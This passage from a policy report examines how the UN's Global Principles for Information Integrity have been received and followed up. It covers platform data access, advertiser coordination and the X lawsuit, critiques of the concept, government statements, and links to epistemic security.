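The EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines. They still face significant obstacles, according to *The world has a new answer to disinformation* (2026), an article from the Nordic research network NORDIS. It is unclear how well the process works, whether outsiders can verify the data platforms provide, and which organisations can afford to analyse it.

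The best evidence on labelling so far comes from research done without this kind of access. Gao and colleagues collected public web pages, and Indicator made its own test posts. These methods can show that Instagram failed to label a particular image, but not how many AI videos Instagram carries or how many people watch them, because only the company has those figures.

### Advertisers

The UN had placed more hope in advertisers than in the platforms. Advertisers' best-known joint effort was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, which members of the World Federation of Advertisers founded in 2019. It set common "brand safety" standards to help companies keep their ads away from harmful content.

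In August 2024, less than two months after the UN launched the Global Principles, X sued the federation and several of its members. It accused them of using the alliance to organise an illegal boycott that had cost X billions of dollars in advertising. X later added more companies, and the defendants eventually included Mars, Unilever, Nestlé, Lego and Shell. The alliance no longer exists, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk’s advertising boycott lawsuit against X’s former sponsors*.

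On 26 March 2026 a federal judge in Dallas dismissed X's case against the advertisers because X had not shown the kind of harm that US competition law addresses, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). Lost revenue or lower prices were not enough by themselves, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform* (2026) explains. X appealed but dropped its claims in July as part of a settlement, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*. Another Texas judge had dismissed a similar suit by the video platform Rumble in January, partly on jurisdictional grounds, but left Rumble free to try again, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company’s antitrust lawsuit*.

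These rulings make coordination less risky than it looked in 2024, but they do not establish that it is generally lawful, and the settlement Engadget describes did not revive the alliance. A company can still follow most of the UN's advice alone, for example by demanding detailed records of where its ads appeared. Sharing lessons with other advertisers, which the UN also recommends, carries more legal risk, especially if they then withdraw from the same platform.

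Some advertising companies have agreed to label the deepfakes they make, including any in their advertisements, a duty that the UN left out in 2024. Dentsu, a large advertising group, and several European offices of the agency McCann did so by signing the part of the EU code that covers users of AI generators.

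## How were the Principles received, and did they become a model for epistemic security policy?

The Global Principles are now a common reference point at the UN, where governments praise them and officials build projects around them. However, there is little evidence that they have changed national law. The main follow-up projects also did not produce a policy on epistemic security, which means protecting a society's ability to produce, share and judge reliable information and to act on it.

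### Welcome, and worries about enforcement

Some of the warmest supporters had helped shape the text. The Forum on Information and Democracy, an international organisation that works with a partnership of states, promised to help implement the Principles. It said in *The Forum welcomes the UN’s Global Principles for Information Integrity* that the text generally reflected recommendations it had already given to UN staff and its partner states.

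Global Partners Digital also recognised several of its own suggestions in the Principles. It welcomed stronger wording on companies' duty to check for human rights harms, better ways for users to appeal, and a broader list of researchers who should get data. It regretted the loss of the separate human rights principle, and that the UN had given its Sustainable Development Goals a section of their own without explaining how they relate to human rights. These complaints are mainly about emphasis, since most of the human rights duties remain.

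The organisation's bigger worry was that the Principles could end up "well-meaning but ultimately toothless" without a way to hold anyone to account. It listed six other non-binding UN texts and plans on related subjects, and thought that having so many could lead to inconsistent use and weak commitment.

A binding treaty on disinformation might have been worse than the voluntary Principles, because governments that jail journalists would have helped to write it. But the UN did not ask companies and states to report on their progress, which it could have done without making the Principles binding.

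### Does the remedy fit the problem?

An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and social justice, praises the UN's analysis but criticises its solutions. The UN blames much of the trouble on platforms that profit from attention, but leaves them to rethink their own business models. According to the essay, measures such as consistent moderation and human rights assessments treat only the symptoms. More user choice might not help much either, because many people keep the default settings and others would choose an algorithm that echoes their views.

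The essay calls for regulation instead. Governments could fund public and community media, require platforms to recommend more diverse material, and make them share revenue with news publishers. An Australian revenue-sharing law raised more than US$140 million for news outlets in its first year.

The UN text is somewhat stronger than the essay suggests. In its chapter on states, the United Nations says governments must prevent and punish human rights abuses by businesses, including through legislation. It also asks them to enforce data privacy, which could limit the tracking behind targeted advertising, and to support public interest media in developing countries. But none of the twelve recommendations to states directly addresses how platforms make money. The UN's fear of censorship explains only part of this gap, since a law on advertising data does not require anyone to decide what is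 true.

UN communications staff have since moved closer to the critics on AI. Their paper *From Principles to Practice* (United Nations, 2025) lists international regulation among the measures needed to address AI's effects on information.

Scott Timcke, a researcher at the African think tank Research ICT Africa, calls much of the current policy "security theater" and thinks even platform regulation would miss the deeper causes. Timcke (2025) argues in *Fighting Disinformation Demands Confronting Social and Economic Drivers* that insecure work, austerity and failing institutions make false explanations attractive. People whom institutions have repeatedly let down may have good reason to distrust official information, and a short media literacy course will not change that.

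The UN partly agrees, and says in the Principles that responses should acknowledge underlying social needs. But its recommendations to states cover rights, media, research and education, and none address jobs or incomes. An information policy probably cannot fix an economy, but Timcke's argument is a reason to expect modest results from such a policy.

### The dispute over the concept

Yadav and colleagues reviewed 48 documents that used the term "information integrity" and found that only 30 defined it. Across these documents they counted 36 different criteria. They criticize the UN's 2024 definition for mixing qualities of information, such as accuracy, with hoped-for results, such as full enjoyment of free expression. They argue that an initiative demanding tighter rules on the accuracy of news and one defending news outlets against political restrictions could both claim to be protecting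 information integrity.

The team prefer the UN's 2023 definition but do not think it is sufficient. Someone with authority can correct a wrong entry in a company database, but in a democracy it also matters who makes the correction, how they make it, and whether the audience accepts it. The team therefore want a concept that also covers how people produce, share, receive and govern information.

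Yadav and Lai (2024), in *What Does Information Integrity Mean for Democracies?*, tried to define information integrity for a whole society. They kept accuracy, consistency and reliability but redefined them for that purpose. Consistency, for example, became steady access to information, which censorship or an internet shutdown would interrupt. They added fidelity (whether audiences understand a message as its sender intended), safety and transparency. An analyst could measure some of these separately, for instance by counting days of internet shutdown, but Yadav and Lai admit that fidelity is hard to measure.

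The UN changed its definition of information integrity again in the 2025 brief, to an ecosystem in which reliable, accurate information is available to all, "enabling people to engage meaningfully in public life". This definition is simpler, but it still combines a condition with its hoped-for results. The brief also defines "risks to information integrity", which the UN had left undefined in 2024, as anything that undermines the information environment and so reduces social trust, good decisions or access to evidence. This covers the closure of a town's only newspaper as well as disinformation campaigns.

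Nina Santos objected to the term "information integrity" before the Principles came out. In *Why Do We Need to Discuss So-called "Information Integrity"?* (2024), she pointed out that almost all the literature on it came from the United States and Europe. She thought the term reflected American worries about foreign interference, while Brazil had more pressing problems, such as concentrated media ownership, inequality and the central role of messaging apps. It was also hard to translate. Portuguese has no exact equivalents for "misinformation" and "disinformation", and the usual translation of "information integrity" suggests a single message that must arrive intact.

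In Santos's example, a government bans a demonstration, claiming a risk to democratic stability, and a social movement says the real aim is to silence criticism. Checking the accuracy of each statement would not settle the dispute, because it is about power and rights. The UN later shifted its focus from the quality of information to the whole information ecosystem, which addresses part of her objection. She wanted Brazil to contest the term's meaning rather than abandon it, and Brazil later became one of the term's main promoters.

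NORDIS, the Nordic research network, makes a similar point about local conditions in a policy brief it described in October 2026. Countries differ in press freedom, public trust and access to reliable news, so one strategy will not suit them all. NORDIS values a concept that connects journalism, elections and platform accountability, but thinks it is too broad to guide action unless each country or region adapts it. They could do this through the national and regional action plans that the UN asked for.

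### Is it a blueprint for censorship?

C-Fam, a socially conservative US advocacy group that follows the UN, calls the Principles a blueprint for industrial censorship. In *UN General Assembly Expands Global Censorship*, it attacks a General Assembly resolution that it says endorses the Principles and gives the Secretary-General and other UN bodies authority over censorship policy for the whole world and all private companies. C-Fam notes that disinformation has no agreed international definition, and says technology companies use the label to suppress legitimate debate on migration, climate and abortion.

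Neither the Principles nor an Assembly endorsement of them would let the Secretary-General order a company to remove a post, so the claim about authority is wrong as far as the Principles are concerned. The text also discourages state censorship. Beyond the legal tests for restricting speech, the UN asks states to ensure that restrictions are exceptional and do not stifle free expression in practice, and to be open about the demands they make of technology and media companies.

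The worry about private companies is harder to dismiss. These legal tests apply to states, so a platform can hide a lawful post about migration without meeting them. The UN asks platforms to respect human rights and offer appeals, but it also wants them to limit the spread of harmful content. A user whose post is hidden then depends on the company's appeal process, and such processes are rare, at least for AI labels.

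A government could also quote the UN's warnings about disinformation and ignore its limits on censorship. Even those limits leave room for abuse, because the permitted grounds for restricting speech include public order and morals, which governments can interpret broadly. ARTICLE 19 had raised a similar concern during the consultation. The final text addresses this concern better than the 2023 draft did, but the UN set up no procedure for objecting when a government misuses the Principles.

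### What governments have said

In the months after the Principles were launched, the UK Government said in *Disinformation is being weaponised against all of us* that it was "proud to support" them. In November 2025, Latvia called them "a key tool" in its foreign ministry's *Statement of Latvia at the UNGA80 4th Committee*.

The Trump administration has repeatedly criticised the EU's platform rules for their effect on Americans and US companies. *Clash over Censorship at UN*, published by C-Fam, likens the UN's policies to those rules, but the comparison is C-Fam's and is not a US government judgement of the Principles. Timcke notes that the administration has decided to leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. UNESCO is a partner in much of the UN's work on information integrity, so the withdrawal may weaken that work whatever the administration thinks of the Principles.

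Russia has focused on the UN's own communications and on Western media policy. In November 2025 the spokesman for its UN mission, Evgeny Uspenskiy, called for impartiality and equal access to information, according to the state news agency TASS. A year later he accused Western countries of pushing alternative views out of the information space, according to *موسكو* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Arabic. Neither remark was about the Principles, but both show how a government that the UK accuses of mass disinformation can appeal to pluralism, a value central to the UN's definition of information integrity.

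China requires AI labels more widely than the UN recommends, but that is no guide to its view of the Principles as a whole.

### From endorsement to policy

Three months after the launch, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact. Like the Principles, it is not binding, but it carries more political weight because governments negotiated it. The Compact calls on companies to identify AI-generated material, with labels and watermarks among the possible methods. The UN describes the Principles as a key resource for states in meeting their Compact commitments. This does not show that the Principles shaped those commitments, since work on the Compact began before Guterres launched the Principles.

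The G20 group of large economies also took up the subject in 2024, under Brazil's presidency. In their Maceió declaration, its digital ministers recognised information integrity as essential for trust in the digital economy and public institutions. Brazil's interest predated the Principles. Santos counted at least four cooperation agreements that Brazil signed in 2023 using the term, and by March 2024 she was already describing the place of information integrity in the G20 agenda.

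The Global Initiative for Information Integrity on Climate Change has gone further than a declaration. Brazil, the UN and UNESCO launched it at the G20 summit in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, and it has a fund for research and practical projects. One of its aims is to study countries that researchers have neglected, which goes some way towards meeting Santos's concern. It also helped to put information integrity on the action agenda of the UN climate conference. Armenia later became the 22nd country to sign a related declaration, according to the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Information integrity at COP30, what’s next to implement the Declaration?*

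Signing a declaration does not require a new policy. In the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Building societal resilience against climate mis and disinformation* (2026), several governments described working within existing frameworks, such as media laws. Portugal cited an environmental education strategy from 2017, which may well fit the UN's advice but cannot have resulted from it, since it predates the Principles by seven years.

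The Principles have also shaped discussions among politicians. Digital Watch's *[Parliamentary session 1] Digital deceit* (2025) reports that a session for parliamentarians at the 2025 Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting, centred on them. In September 2026 Brazil and three parts of the UN system hosted an Information Integrity Solutions Dialogue in New York. Participants reaffirmed the Principles as a common framework and presented projects on research, literacy and platform accountability, according to Global Issues' *Collective action needed to tackle global information crisis, UN-led dialogue hears* (2026), a republished UN News report.

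### Did the UN keep its own promises?

The UN made seven commitments in the Principles, and its record on them is mixed. It has clearly kept its promise to advocate for the Principles. It has also supported coalitions, including the climate initiative and one run by the UN Development Programme, featured in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #52 Strengthening Information Integrity Through Coalitions* (2025).

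The UN's 2025 brief set out a method for training and guidance called "3R", for research, risk assessment and response. Suppose an anonymous account claims that UN peacekeepers have poisoned a village well. Staff would first investigate who is behind the claim, what tactics they use and whom they want to reach. If few people see the post and interest fades within a day, the risk is very low and routine monitoring is enough. The risk is high if influential people spread the claim across several platforms, news media pick it up and some users call for violence. The mission should then activate its crisis plans, work with partners and consider extra protection for its staff. The response may also include educating people beforehand and working to rebuild trust afterwards.

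The method gives an organisation a practical routine, but it does not test whether companies or governments follow the Principles.

It is less clear whether the UN has kept its promise of a central unit in the Secretariat. An "information integrity team" in the communications department wrote the 2025 brief, but that doesn't show that the team coordinates work across the UN, as a central unit would. The promised multilingual online hub was still unfinished more than two years after the Principles were launched. Its likely successor is the Global Information Integrity Exchange, which would share research, tools and training materials. The UN was still developing it in October 2026.

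### Epistemic security

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues set out the idea of epistemic security in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute. They wanted to protect a society's ability to make well-informed decisions together, especially in a crisis that demands quick action. The threats they described include adversaries who mislead people deliberately, "blunderers" who do so in good faith, people's limited attention, and closed communities that may reject reliable information from outside.

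The Global Principles address many of the same problems as epistemic security policy, but they start from each person's right to seek, receive and share information. If a city's water supply became contaminated, the Principles would have the authorities publish a timely, accurate warning and leave residents free to question it. Epistemic security also depends on whether enough people see the warning, believe it and boil their water in time. A city could respect everyone's rights and still fail at this if residents didn't trust the authorities.

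Guterres did not present the Principles as an epistemic security policy, and none of the follow-up described above turned them into one. The UN's requests on trust, resilience and crisis information would still help with epistemic security, and the 3R method brings the two approaches closer. Later writers on epistemic security may cite the Principles, but they would be a model only if they guided the design of an actual policy.

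The UK's recent policy starts instead from the threat posed by hostile states. In *The UK is deeply concerned by the growing threats to information integrity* (2026), a statement to a General Assembly committee on 3 November, the UK Government's spokesman warned of an "industrial-scale assault by hostile actors". He did not mention the Principles, but cited 31 new sanctions against Russian disinformation networks and a planned National Centre for Information Defence to detect and disrupt attacks by hostile states.

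The omission is noticeable because the UK Government's 2025 statement under the same title had again described the UK as "proud to support" the Principles. The omission does not prove that the UK has abandoned them. The 2026 speech thanked the UN's communications department for its work on information integrity and, like the Principles, called for the protection of independent journalists. In April 2026, the UK Government's *The United Kingdom remains steadfast in its commitment to media freedom* had also promised continued support for the Global Digital Compact.

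The planned centre also covers only part of what Seger and her colleagues meant by epistemic security. It might expose a Russian network that spreads a false rumour about a vaccine, but its stated task does not extend to a British parent who passes the rumour on in good faith.
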